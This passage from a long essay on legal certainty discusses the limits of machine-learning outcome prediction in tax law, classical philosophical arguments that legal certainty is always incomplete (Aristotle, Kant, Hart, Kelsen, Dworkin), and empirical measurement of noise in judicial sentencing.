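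The models agreed with the courts' decisions 94.7 per cent of the time on average, and each published US tax model reached at least 90 per cent. They learned from hundreds of rulings on a question, a small number for machine learning. According to Griffin and Alarie in January 2022, lawyers read the rulings because language models could not match them at catching the nuances of a judgment. By 2023 Blue J had released a research tool built on large language models.

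Predicting 90 per cent of outcomes correctly would be a considerable achievement if the cases divided evenly, but it is less impressive when one side nearly always wins. For example, taxpayers sometimes try to have income from their services taxed as the income of a related person or company. Only 5.8 per cent of the rulings on such arrangements went the taxpayer's way, so someone who always predicted that the taxpayer would lose would have been right about 94 per cent of the time without software.

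Blue J's forecasts for individual cases were often less confident than the average suggests. TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code* (2022) lists headlines that include forecasts at 68, 74, 77 and 95 per cent. If those percentages were accurate, about one of the four forecasts should have been wrong. Contested cases are probably harder to predict than the average past ruling, which is one of several general limits on outcome prediction.

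### What a taxpayer learns

A forecast can make a vague standard, such as the economic substance doctrine, more useful. Under the US tax code, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from its tax effects and she has a "substantial purpose" for it other than saving tax. She cannot tell from these phrases how much change or purpose is enough.

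Alarie describes a model that turns this standard into a set of questions. He and his colleagues chose the factors that leading cases mention most often, along with many of those in a 2011 directive from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. The questions include whether the taxpayer negotiated a better price, whether everyone involved could choose how to use the cash they received, whether the taxpayer expected a profit before tax, and whether she could have achieved the stated business purpose with lower transaction costs. The model gives a predicted outcome with a percentage, and the user can change one answer to see how the percentage changes.

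One of his test cases is *Johnson v. Commissioner*. The taxpayer had leased colour separations for printing stamps and claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and tax credits. The separations were supposedly worth more than $280,000 but brought in $14 in two years. The Tax Court rejected the claim. Given these facts, the model predicts "no economic substance" with 92 per cent confidence. If the stamps had offered a real prospect of profit, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 77 per cent.

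Suppose a taxpayer is considering a similar scheme. Any competent adviser could tell her that profit matters and that the scheme looks bad. She would also learn from the model roughly how bad it looks, and that she would probably lose even if the scheme had a real prospect of profit.

That difference of fifteen points may change her decision. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is normally 20 per cent of the disallowed tax benefit. Suppose the benefit is $10,000, the IRS is certain to challenge it, and she ignores legal fees and the cost of the scheme. With an 8 per cent chance of winning, she would lose an average of $1,040 by claiming the benefit (0.08 × $10,000 − 0.92 × $2,000). With a 23 per cent chance, she would gain an average of $760 (0.23 × $10,000 − 0.77 × $2,000), even though she would still probably lose in court.

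A good forecast can help people obey the law or find ways around it. Alarie (2020), in *Ahead by a Century*, expects tax law to become so well targeted that "tax avoidance as we know it will cease to exist". That could happen if the government used forecasting tools to find and close gaps, but giving the forecasts only to taxpayers might increase avoidance.

### A forecast is not a legal entitlement

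A driver accused of speeding at 75 can point to the sign that sets the limit at 80. But a taxpayer with a favourable forecast cannot demand the predicted result if the court decides against her, however reliable the software has been.

Alschner distinguishes the "soft" predictability that lawyers offer, an estimate of what a court will probably do, from the "hard" predictability of the legal singularity, where the law itself would specify the answer. Machine learning gives probabilities, so it offers only the soft kind. Alschner is sympathetic to Aidid and Alarie's book, but he thinks they should have paid more attention to the older method of writing laws as logical rules that a computer can execute. That method gives definite answers, but it is laborious and often impossible where the law is messy.

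A forecast also depends on facts that the court has yet to find. In a case about a company called Chemoil, Blue J's model put the chance of a finding of no economic substance at 83 per cent. Blue J's *Chemoil* says that this figure relied solely on the government's account of the facts, since the company's response was not yet available. The model therefore estimated only how a court would classify the facts as the government alleged them.

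A defender can fairly reply that a lawyer's opinion doesn't entitle anyone to the predicted outcome either, yet people plan around legal opinions all the time. On Gometz's factual definition, legal certainty requires only that people foresee what will happen. If forecasts were right 999 times in 1,000, few people would care that they weren't guaranteed. This reply works for ordinary planning, but less well for the person in the thousandth case, who followed the software's advice and has no claim against anyone on that basis.

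A machine's prediction would give a person a claim only if an authority bound itself to follow it. Alarie, Niblett and Albert Yoon proposed something close to this in a 2016 paper, *Regulation by Machine*. According to Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017), they saw machine learning as a promising way to regulate human activity, and one of their examples was the classification of workers. If a tax agency promised to treat everyone whom a model classified as an independent contractor as one, a worker could rely on the result, at least against the agency. But that promise would be a rule made by the agency, and it would protect the worker even if the model predicted court decisions badly.

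### Someone still has to choose the goal

In a talk on the same paper, Alarie went beyond predicting what judges will decide. York University reports that he believes properly trained algorithms will make more accurate decisions than human regulators, lawyers and judges. The tax models cannot support this claim, because their accuracy measures only how often they agree with official decisions. Showing that a machine decides better than judges requires first defining a good decision.

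Micro-directives raise the same problem earlier. A machine told only to minimise road deaths would set speed limits close to zero. To get a sensible limit, somebody must decide how much extra risk to accept for quicker journeys, and people disagree about that. The emissions example involves a similar choice. In it, Alarie and colleagues give larger companies tougher standards to distribute the credits evenly. Halving emissions does not require an even distribution, so a government would have to want one for some other reason.

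Aidid and Alarie do not deny this. They expect human regulators to check that machine-made rules serve the government's objectives, and their first feature of complete law is a proper balance among competing goals. But legislators often agree on a word like "reasonable" because they cannot agree on the balance. If a machine needed an exact objective, they would have to settle the balance openly or leave it to whoever configures the system. Settling it openly would make the law more certain and arguably more democratic. If they left it to the system's designers, citizens would get precise commands without knowing who had chosen the balance behind them.

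Personal commands also affect uniformity, because two drivers on the same road could have different limits. The legal scholar Robert F. Weber objects that law should apply generally to everyone and that very specific law weakens the sense of community that law creates. Aidid and Alarie reply, as Alarie and colleagues report, that the law already expects more of people with special skills. For instance, businesspeople with a tax background are more likely than others to face penalties for errors in their returns. This is a good answer to the claim that treating people differently is always wrong, but it leaves open which differences should count. Market value and driving experience may be acceptable grounds for a stricter rule, while other grounds would be plainly unfair, and a forecast of what courts do cannot settle which grounds are acceptable.

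Alarie has become more confident since 2016. In September 2026, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, he said that he was "even more convinced it's possible" and that ChatGPT had made many of the criticisms seem quaint. He said that many of his critics had raised empirical questions by claiming that computers could not do what he described. He is right that better models can refute such objections, but they do not resolve the objections about entitlement and goals, or Markou's view that what the programme promises is no longer law.

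Alarie's new book with Samuel Becher, *Superjustice* (2026), moves from legal prediction to the design of institutions, according to the University of Toronto's page *Benjamin Alarie*. In the book's description in Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026), law would adapt to individual circumstances while staying fair, and partly decentralised government would give communities more power. Alarie still expects machines to supply most of the missing certainty, but he now gives more attention to the institutions that would have to decide what the machines are for.

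## The case that legal certainty must always be incomplete

The argument that the law will always lack some certainty is much older than Alarie's programme. Aristotle gave a version in the fourth century BC, and Kant, Wittgenstein, Kelsen, Hart and Hayek gave others, mostly without computers in mind. Some of their reasons depend on the weaknesses of human lawmakers, while others would apply to any decision-maker, including a machine. Some of the reasons concern whether existing law settles a case, which is a different question from whether anyone can foresee the decision.

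### General laws and particular cases

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how it can be just to depart from the law. He reasons that every law is general, but on some matters no general statement can be correct. On these matters, legislators choose what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. Aristotle does not blame them, because the defect lies "in the nature of the subject-matter", which is human action. When an exception arises, he thinks it is right to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done if he had been present. He compares this correction to the lead ruler that masons on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of each stone.

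Aristotle's point shows only that general laws will sometimes give wrong results, not that results will be hard to foresee. A judge who never made exceptions would be very easy to predict. The point becomes an argument about certainty only if we add that judges will correct some of the bad results and that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones. That is a fair description of most courts, but courts could change.

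Casey and Niblett's micro-directives are an attempt to fit the law to each case in advance. Enough specific commands would produce far fewer bad results than a single general law, but each command would still cover many situations. A speed limit set for a particular road, hour, amount of rain and level of driving experience would still apply to both a commuter and a father taking an injured child to hospital. A system could assess the actual driver and issue a command on the spot, but then she could not have known it the day before. Aristotle also objected to frequent change. In a passage of the *Politics* that Munger (2026) quotes, he argues that people obey laws only from habit, which takes time to form, so readily replacing old laws with new ones weakens them all.

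### Rules for applying rules

Kant raised a different difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Any rules for deciding whether a particular thing falls under a rule would themselves have to be applied, and someone would again have to decide whether they covered that thing. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent which people can practise but cannot learn from instructions, and he remarked that a judge may know many fine legal rules and still stumble in applying them. He later called judgement the faculty "for thinking the particular under the universal", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* records.

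Wittgenstein made a similar point about games in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If a player doubts how to apply a rule, a second rule can remove the doubt, but he may doubt how to apply the second, and so on. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) discusses Wittgenstein's example of a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper can look up "red" on a colour chart, but he has no second chart for how to use the first, and Wittgenstein wrote that "explanations come to an end somewhere".

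The argument is that applying a rule takes either another rule or an ability that is not a rule. The series of rules cannot go on for ever, so every application ultimately depends on an ability that nobody has written down. Beccaria's judge would need that ability even if every offence were clearly defined.

The regress also applies to machines, but it stops at how they were built or trained. A speed camera needs no further rule for comparing two numbers, because engineers built it to compare them. A language model has no complete rulebook for recognising a vehicle either, but training has given it a tendency to call some things vehicles and not others. This tendency serves the same function as Kant's talent, and such tendencies can be extremely regular. Almost everyone who sees a bus agrees that it is a vehicle. Wittgenstein himself warned against exaggerating the problem. Someone could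 imagine an abyss behind his front door every morning, but it does not follow that people are in doubt when they leave the house.

The economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), accepted that some rules "can never be put into explicit form" but thought this did little harm. Judges may know such rules only as a sense of justice, and outsiders may recognise them only because they lead to consistent decisions. Hayek thought it essential that people can predict what courts will do, whether or not anyone can state all the rules. If he is right, the regress rules out getting complete certainty from a text but leaves open how much certainty people could get from experience.

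### A frame with several lawful decisions

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen traced the incompleteness of legal certainty to the way legal authority passes from one body to the next. A constitution authorises statutes, and statutes authorise judgments. The higher norm guides the making of the lower one but, in his view, never fully determines it. He therefore called the higher norm a frame. Any decision inside the frame is lawful, and choosing one takes an act of will as well as knowledge. Stanley Paulson, a Kelsen scholar, describes two steps, in which the legal scholar lists the possible interpretations and the official picks one.

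Lawmakers often leave this room for discretion on purpose. *Validity and Correctness in Kelsen's Theory of Legal Interpretation* gives two of Kelsen's examples. A health law requires precautions when an epidemic breaks out but lets the authorities choose them, because diseases differ. A criminal statute allows either a fine or prison and sets only the upper and lower limits. Discretion can also arise unintentionally, when a phrase has two meanings, the wording seems to depart from what the legislature wanted, or two provisions of one statute contradict each other. Kelsen held that no method of interpretation can then identify one reading as correct.

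Kelsen used "indeterminacy" to mean discretion. Luzzati, in *Discretion and "Indeterminacy" in Kelsen's Theory of Legal Interpretation*, considers it a mistake to read Kelsen's theory as one about vague language, as readers often do. A penalty of three to five years is precise, but the judge still has to choose a sentence within that range, and clearer wording would not help her choose.

Kelsen's reasons do not quite support his conclusion that the higher norm never settles everything. *Validity and Correctness* reports the Spanish legal theorist Juan Ruiz Manero's objection that listing what can make norms indeterminate does not prove that every norm is indeterminate in every case. Eugenio Bulygin, another theorist, still accepts the conclusion, but for a reason Kelsen did not give. He argues that judges must apply the general words of norms to particular facts, which always leaves some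 vagueness. Kelsen's wording in 1934 was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that interpretation leads "not necessarily to a single decision", which allows that it sometimes does.

The larger difficulty is that a judge's choice can be legally free and still easy to predict. Suppose a statute allows three to five years and every judge in the country gives four for an ordinary offence. Kelsen's frame contains many lawful sentences, but any local lawyer would correctly predict four years. The scholar's list of lawful sentences doesn't show how likely each one is, which is mainly what a forecaster needs and can often learn from past practice. She also shouldn't rely too much on the frame, because Kelsen accepted that a decision outside it may still become valid law.

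Kelsen's argument applies to machines as fully as to people, since it depends only on how legal powers fit together. If a legislature gave a program the same sentencing range, the program would have discretion. But if it always returned the same sentence for the same file, and defendants' lawyers could run it themselves, hardly any uncertainty would remain at that stage. Kelsen might not have objected to the added certainty. Gometz notes that the 1960 edition of Kelsen's *Pure Theory of Law* ends by stressing drafting techniques that minimize ambiguity, so that the law can be as certain as possible.

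### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the most influential version of the argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He begins with a father teaching his son how to behave in church. If the father takes off his own hat and tells the boy to watch, the boy has to guess what matters, such as whether he must use the same hand or may put the hat back on once he is inside. If the father instead says that every man and boy must take off his hat, he seems to remove the guesswork.

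Hart thought that the verbal rule removes less of it than people suppose. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the word covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. There are reasons for and against using it, and no convention settles the matter. An official then has to ask whether roller skates resemble a car closely enough in the respects that count, which is much like the boy's problem with the hat. Rules of interpretation reduce such doubts but cannot abolish them, because they too consist of general words. This is what Hart meant by the open texture of law. (The boy's problem is also that of an outcome prediction model, which sees many decisions and has to work out which features of the cases mattered.)

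Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's classification to distinguish three kinds of unclear language, which create different obstacles. A rule about "banks" is ambiguous because it might concern finance or rivers, but the context normally shows which. "Blue" is vague because some shades are neither clearly blue nor clearly something else, though a legislature could settle those cases by fixing a measured boundary. "Democracy" is contestable because people with different values disagree about what it requires, and more data or a sharper boundary would not bring them to agree. Krištofík argues that when lawmakers use indeterminate words, they require whoever applies the law to make a value judgement. He treats this as the real limit on automation, and one that no technical improvement will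 remove.

Hart had a deeper argument, which would hold even in a perfectly precise language. Lawmakers are "men, not gods", and they cannot know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring. This ignorance of fact leads to a second handicap, indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles from the park had cars and buses in mind, and they decided that quiet was worth more than access for cars. They never thought of a child's electric toy car, so they never decided whether quiet was also worth more than the child's fun. Because the lawmakers left that question open, a judge has to decide it, and the decision makes the aim of the rule a little more definite.

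Computers can do much to reduce ignorance of fact. Before voting on the ban, a council could have a language model list ten thousand odd things that people might bring into a park, surely including toy cars. But the councillors would then have to decide whether to ban each of the ten thousand. They could ask the model to predict their decisions and adopt its predictions unread, but that would itself be a decision to let the model settle how much quiet matters. Indeterminacy of aim therefore remains for any system meant to carry out goals that people have not yet fully formed.

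This incompleteness matters less to someone who can ask an official before acting. Hart was describing rules that people apply to themselves "without further official direction". He also described a technique in which a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" but postpones any penalty until an official body has said what rate is fair. A park authority could do something similar for parents. If a mother asks on Friday about a toy car and gets a binding answer, she knows the legal consequences of taking it to the park on Saturday, even though no existing rule settled them. An automated authority could answer millions of such questions in seconds. The toy manufacturer would gain less, because it has to invest now in products that will reach the park in three years and that nobody has ruled on yet. In Gometz's terms, such a system would give people accurate forecasts without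 making them much more far-sighted.

Hart also admitted that lawmakers can make the law more certain by fixing definitions. They can pick a few features of the plain case, such as wheels and a motor, and permanently treat anything that has them as a vehicle. This would settle in advance whether a toy car or a motorised wheelchair counts. Hart objected that this means deciding issues "in the dark", before anyone knows what they are, so his argument is partly about how much certainty is worth. Even fixed definitions would leave a little uncertainty. Luzzati observes that terms of quantity are vague too, because every measurement is approximate, so a driver clocked at 80.2 in an 80 zone may still have room to argue.

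### What the court will believe

A mistake at any stage of forecasting a court's decision can make the whole forecast wrong. A forecaster may understand the law perfectly and still be wrong about the facts that the court will find. Someone who lent a friend £5,000 in cash, without a receipt or a witness, has a right to repayment but may well lose in court. People who agree on the facts may still classify them differently. Gometz imagines police officers who have arrested the kidnappers of several children and beat one kidnapper to find out where the children are. A lawyer and a court could agree on exactly what the officers did but disagree on whether the Italian Penal Code's defence of necessity excuses them.

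Some invented figures show how quickly this adds up. Suppose a lawyer is right about the facts that the court will find 90 per cent of the time, about which norm governs them 95 per cent, about what the norm means 85 per cent, and about the remedy 90 per cent. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, the chance that she is right throughout is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.654.

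She is never worse than 85 per cent at any single stage, yet about one complete forecast in three contains a mistake.

The 65 per cent figure assumes that the lawyer's mistakes are independent of one another. Difficult cases are often difficult in several ways, and if all her mistakes fell in the same cases, her complete forecasts could be right as often as 85 per cent of the time. If her mistakes never overlapped, the figure would be 60 per cent. She may also predict the right result despite making a mistake along the way. In a case that one side must either win or lose, perhaps half of her faulty forecasts would still name the winner, which would raise her score from 65 to about 83 per cent. The compounding of errors therefore reduces the accuracy of forecasts of exact sentences and sums of money more than that of forecasts of who will win.

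Legal software can improve only some of the stages. Even with perfect knowledge of the norm, its meaning and the remedy, this lawyer would be right only 90 per cent of the time, because the remaining stage depends on witnesses and documents. To be right 99 per cent of the time overall, she would need about 99.75 per cent accuracy at each of the four stages.

Every judge needs evidence, and a machine judge would lack the same receipt a human judge lacks. People reduce this uncertainty when they sign a contract or install a camera. In *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, Mireille Hildebrandt also points to the burden of proof, which determines who loses when nobody can establish what happened. The lender with no receipt may therefore be able to foresee the outcome quite accurately, even if she finds it unfair.

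### People do new things

Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, adds an argument based on changes in human behavior. The earlier arguments would apply even if people did the same things year after year. Fagan starts from two conditions that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set for machine learning: there must be a regularity that the machine can detect, and later cases must come from the same source as the cases it learned from. Fagan argues that people keep disrupting both, so a system that learns from the past will always make some errors about the future. In his example from the game of go, if the champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained.

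People also react to measures that lawmakers base on a forecast. Fagan imagines Wisconsin building a dam to protect 2,000 families from flooding. Once the valley is safe, more families move in, and the dam protects 2,200. Similarly, taxpayers learn which transactions the courts reject and design new ones. Blue J's tests on past rulings measure how well its models generalise to similar cases, but not how well they would perform after taxpayers had changed their behaviour in response to the models.

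Hildebrandt draws a stronger conclusion. Forecasters face a known risk only if future cases are distributed like the training data. Otherwise they face uncertainty, meaning they do not know the probabilities. She places judging on the uncertain side and calls models of such behaviour "unreliable by definition", because people anticipate the consequences of what they do. That goes too far, since insurers' customers also respond to prices and rules, and insurers still forecast claims well enough to stay in business. Anticipation makes models go out of date, but the speed varies and can only be learned by checking.

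Some of the limits Fagan describes are stronger than others. He says that machine learning needs about 5,000 labelled examples in each category to approach human performance, but that figure comes from a 2016 textbook and described the methods of the time. Blue J's models learned from hundreds of rulings, and language models can now sort cases into a new category from a written description. A limit that is harder to overcome is the lack of data on events that never occur. If judges jailed every defendant of above-average height, no amount of data would show how tall defendants behave on release. This limit mainly affects risk assessment, not outcome prediction.

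Novelty is the limit that no method can remove, for human lawyers as much as for machines. Fagan supports this claim partly with quantum physics, arguing that truly spontaneous action has no input from which anyone could compute it. The claim holds without the physics, because nobody today has information about the contracts, devices and schemes that people will invent ten years from now.

But legal certainty concerns the consequences of acts, and a person who invents a new scheme can describe it to a lawyer or a program and ask how a court would treat it. Either may reason well from older cases, just as lawyers once applied the law of carriages to cars. Fagan expects machines to do well in stable, closed areas of law and to need constant updating in open ones. Although he rejects perfect prediction, he does not claim that forecasts about new things are worthless.

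### Easy cases and right answers

The usual reply to all these arguments is that most legal questions are easy, and those who make the arguments largely agree. Hart wrote that rules work smoothly "over the great mass of ordinary cases", and that general words would be useless otherwise. Gometz gives the example of a document filed after a strict deadline. Anyone can count the days and foresee that the court will refuse it, barring an outright mistake.

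Hayek thought that legal certainty could never be complete, but that people underestimated it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a state can never govern entirely by rules announced beforehand, because those who make and administer the law are "fallible men". Machines are fallible too, but he gave no reason to think that errors could not become very rare. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he called complete certainty an ideal that people must try to approach but can never perfectly attain. He also complained that it had become fashionable to belittle how much certainty there was. Lawyers spend their time on litigation, and people mostly litigate when the outcome is in doubt. He argued that certainty should be judged by the disputes that never reach a court because the result is practically certain once somebody looks up the law.

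Hayek was surely right that court cases make the law look less certain than it is, but his own measure can overstate certainty, because people also stay out of court for unrelated reasons. Gometz lists the expense of a lawsuit and the small value of what is in dispute. A tenant who gives up a £300 deposit because a lawyer would cost £1,000 may have had no idea who would win. To use Hayek's measure properly, a researcher would have to ask people why they did not sue.

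The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that the law leaves a gap for judges to fill by choice when the rules run out in hard cases. He argued that the law also contains principles. His most famous example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to make sure of an inheritance. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but New York's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that judges should look for the interpretation that fits past law and shows it in its best moral light. He imagined a judge with superhuman powers, called Hercules, who could do this fully, and he held that there is almost always one right answer. Disagreement among lawyers does not refute him, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer.

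If Dworkin is right, Hart and Kelsen were wrong to say that existing law leaves such cases open. But a right answer helps people plan only if they can expect courts to reach it. The English judges who ruled on marital rape in late 1990 were all trying to state the law correctly, and they divided two to one. Dworkin's theory would not have helped a man predict which of them would hear his case. A very capable machine might be a better Hercules than any judge, but Dworkin offered no way to check its answers except more of the legal and moral argument that judges already disagree about. His thesis concerns whether a decision is correct, so it could be true even in a legal system whose decisions were very hard to foresee. Conversely, Hart and Kelsen could be right that the law often leaves judges a choice, while judges make that choice so consistently that hardly anyone is surprised.

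None of these writers estimated how large the gap is, and their arguments give no way to calculate it. Aristotle's exceptions and Hart's open texture are consistent with a legal system in which one decision in five surprises a good lawyer, or only one in a million. Hart expected the size of the gap to differ between fields. A rule against killing can be fairly definite, because few circumstances change how people see a killing and legislators can list most of them, such as self-defence. A rule requiring a "fair rate" is clear only at the extremes, and most real disputes fall between them. Writers who call legal certainty an illusion therefore need evidence of how often decisions surprise people, and so do those who expect machines to make such surprises negligible.

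## The sceptical view and the evidence on how human judges differ

American lawyers were calling legal certainty an illusion long before anyone counted how often judges disagreed. In *The Path of the Law*, a lecture published in 1897, Holmes said that judges write their decisions in the language of logic, which appeals to a human longing for certainty, but that "certainty generally is illusion". He thought the decisions rested on a choice between competing social interests, which judges often made without noticing. For instance, a court can always read an unwritten condition into a contract, so its logic doesn't explain why it does so in a particular case. On this view, judges who dissent have not simply made an error in logic.

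Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would, who cares little for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, and so asks what the courts are likely to do. Holmes defined a legal duty as a prediction that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court. He was hopeful about such predictions. He thought people could master the whole body of them in a reasonable time, and that nearly every new effort of legal thought aimed to make them more precise. He helped to inspire legal realism, the view that factors other than legal rules strongly influence judges' decisions. The opposing view, formalism, is that judges decide, or should decide, by legal rules alone. Johnston, in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, describes pragmatic realists from Holmes to Llewellyn to Richard Posner as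 optimists who expected the law to become more predictable.

H. L. A. Hart replied that a judge cannot treat the law as a prediction of her own ruling. To decide whether 85 miles an hour was a reasonable speed, she would have to predict her own decision, and that prediction would give her no reason to rule either way. She could also never make a legal mistake, because whatever she ruled would be the predicted outcome. A trial judge might try to predict the court of appeal instead, but the highest court has no court above it to predict. Hart thought that judges use rules as standards for reaching and justifying decisions, and that this is why outsiders can predict them. A lawyer foresees that a court will reject a late document because she knows that judges consider themselves bound by the deadline.

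Hart's reply succeeds against Holmes's definition of law but does not affect Holmes's practical point that clients pay lawyers for forecasts. Gometz's account of legal certainty depends only on that practical point, so a sceptic can give up the definition and still claim that the forecasts are bad.

### Judge Alpha and Judge Beta

Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, made the strongest form of that claim. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank (1930) argued that people long for much more legal certainty than courts could ever provide. In a preface to the 1949 printing, he divided the sceptics into two groups. "Rule skeptics" such as Llewellyn thought the official rules were a poor guide to decisions, but hoped to find more reliable regularities behind those rules. Frank counted himself among the "fact skeptics", who thought that most lawsuits would remain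 unpredictable before trial however clear the rules became, because nobody could foresee which witnesses the judge or jury would believe.

His example is a promissory note, a written promise to pay money. The law on such notes is about as precise as law gets. But the man who signed one can say that the holder tricked him, and the case then depends on conflicting testimony. Judge Alpha might believe the holder, while Judge Beta, hearing the same witnesses, might believe the signer, even though their written opinions would state identical rules. An appeal would rarely help the loser, because appeal judges read a transcript, cannot see how the witnesses behaved, and usually accept the trial court's version of the facts.

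Frank thought Alpha and Beta would differ partly because judges and jurors react, often unconsciously, to red hair, high-pitched voices, thick glasses or nervous tics. Outsiders may be able to guess a judge's political or religious prejudices, but he thought these reactions were too personal for anyone to find general patterns in them. A lawyer whose client has not yet sued usually doesn't even know which judge would hear the case.

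Despite his reputation as a sceptic, Frank conceded that able lawyers guess correctly in most appeals, and usually also in trials where the two sides agree on the facts. His doubts were about trials with disputed facts and oral testimony, which he thought made up the majority. The imaginary lawyer in the last section predicted the court's view of the facts correctly 90 per cent of the time, and Frank would have put the figure far lower for such trials. But he relied on courtroom experience and collected no figures.

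Judges can disagree even when the facts are not in dispute. *Charting the Influences on the Judicial Mind* (Sisk, Heise and Morriss, 1998) studies judicial reasoning using the rulings of hundreds of federal trial judges who had to decide in 1988 whether Congress's new sentencing system was constitutional. The question was the same in every courtroom and did not depend on whom the judge believed, yet many judges ruled each way. Frank was therefore wrong if he meant that clear facts nearly always make a trial judge predictable, although the division ended once the Supreme Court upheld the system in 1989.

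### Exceptions and expectations

In *Legal Uncertainty*, the American law professor Anthony D'Amato argues that courts make such problems worse over time. He holds that legal systems tend to unravel their own rules, so that the rules' content and application become less and less certain. He considers attempts to reverse the process "at best holding actions".

Litigation could make a clear rule uncertain by adding exceptions to it. Suppose that a claim fails if the claimant files it more than thirty days after an accident. A man who spent those thirty days in a coma has good reason to pay a lawyer to argue for an exception, and a sympathetic court may grant one. The next claimant asks for an exception because of pneumonia, and the one after that because of a sick child who needed care. After twenty years of such cases, a woman with influenza cannot tell whether she is too late, although she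 would have known at once under the original rule. The clause on violent felonies that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson* had a similar history.

But courts and legislatures also remove uncertainty. After the first ruling, everyone knows how the law treats claimants in comas, and a legislature can replace complicated exceptions with a new rule, as Montana did with its speed limits. D'Amato calls the drift towards uncertainty inexorable, but that would be true only if new doubts arose in every field faster than courts and legislatures removed old ones, and examples on either side cannot settle whether they do.

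An exception may even make the law easier for ordinary people to foresee. Most people would expect a court to make allowances for a man in a coma. Ofer Raban, another American law professor, builds a general argument on such expectations in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* (2010), where he accuses his colleagues of confusing two abilities. Lawyers can easily predict how a court will apply a clear rule to known facts, but people who sign contracts or buy insurance need to predict the consequences of what they are doing, and a clear rule can mislead them about those consequences.

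One of his cases concerns a contractor who agreed to replace the metal cover of a company's steam turbine and to pay for any "injury to property". A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had understood the clause to cover only third parties' property. Under the traditional rule, courts ignore such evidence when the words are clear, so a lawyer could have told the contractor that he would lose. But if his account was true, that result would have gone against what both sides expected when they signed. California's highest court adopted a vaguer test, which admits evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably bear.

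In another case, a Michigan statute prevented people from recovering insurance benefits for losses incurred more than a year before they sued. An insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before refusing his claim. The state's supreme court applied the statute's plain words and let him recover only for losses in the year before his lawsuit. The judges thought they were protecting people's ability to rely on a clear text, but as Raban says, the customer could have protected himself only by suing before he had any reason to.

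Raban is right that precise words do not guarantee foreseeability. He argues that this is because words such as "fair" and "reasonable" copy standards that people already use in daily life. That works where people share an expectation and courts can find out what it was, but a driver on an empty highway has no idea what speed a jury will consider reasonable. Raban also relies on selected examples and does not survey what people expected. Finally, he assumes that judges who apply the same vague standard will mostly reach the same result, and researchers can test that assumption.

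### Measuring the difference between judges

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposed a way to do this in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, as distinct from bias, which is an average error in one direction. A court whose harsh and lenient mistakes cancel out is free of bias but could still be very noisy.

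To measure noise, researchers give several judges the same set of cases. Suppose two judges each sentence the same fraudster and the same robber, with these results in years:

| | Fraud | Robbery | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Average for the case | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Judge B is harsher overall. The judges' averages, 4 and 8, are each two years from the general average of 6, so the *level noise*, or variation in average severity, is 2. If the judges differed only in average severity, Judge A would always give two years less than the average for the case, or 2 years for the fraud and 6 for the robbery. He actually gives 3 and 5, so he is a year harsher on the fraud and a year more lenient on the robbery than expected. Judge B is a year more lenient on the fraud and a year harsher on the robbery than expected. These different responses to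 particular cases are *pattern noise*, which here is 1.

The two kinds add up when squared:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average. In the example, the judges' sentences lie 1 year from the average in the fraud case and 3 years from it in the robbery case. The average of the squared distances is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, which equals 2² + 1².

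Pattern noise has two parts. One is stable, as when a judge always takes fraud unusually seriously. The other, called *occasion noise*, is variation within one judge, who might have decided the same case differently on another day. The squares of these two parts also add up to the square of pattern noise, but separating the parts requires the same judge to decide the same case more than once.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein applied the method to an older survey, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). To find out how far federal judges differed and why, the researchers had asked 208 of them to sentence the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7.0 years. System noise was 3.4 years, with level noise and pattern noise at about 2.4 years each (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). Two judges picked at random would differ by an average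 of 3.8 years over the same defendant. There were only 3 cases in which all the judges agreed that the defendant should go to prison.

A defence lawyer can read these numbers as the likely error in her forecasts. If she knows the average sentence for a case exactly but not who will hear it, her typical error is 3.4 years. If she also knows who the judge is and how severe that judge generally is, the error falls to 2.4 years. To do better, she has to know how that judge reacts to that sort of case. Half of the variance therefore comes from judges' general harshness or leniency, which local lawyers tend to know about. The other half is closer to what Frank described, although part of it may be stable enough for an observer to learn.

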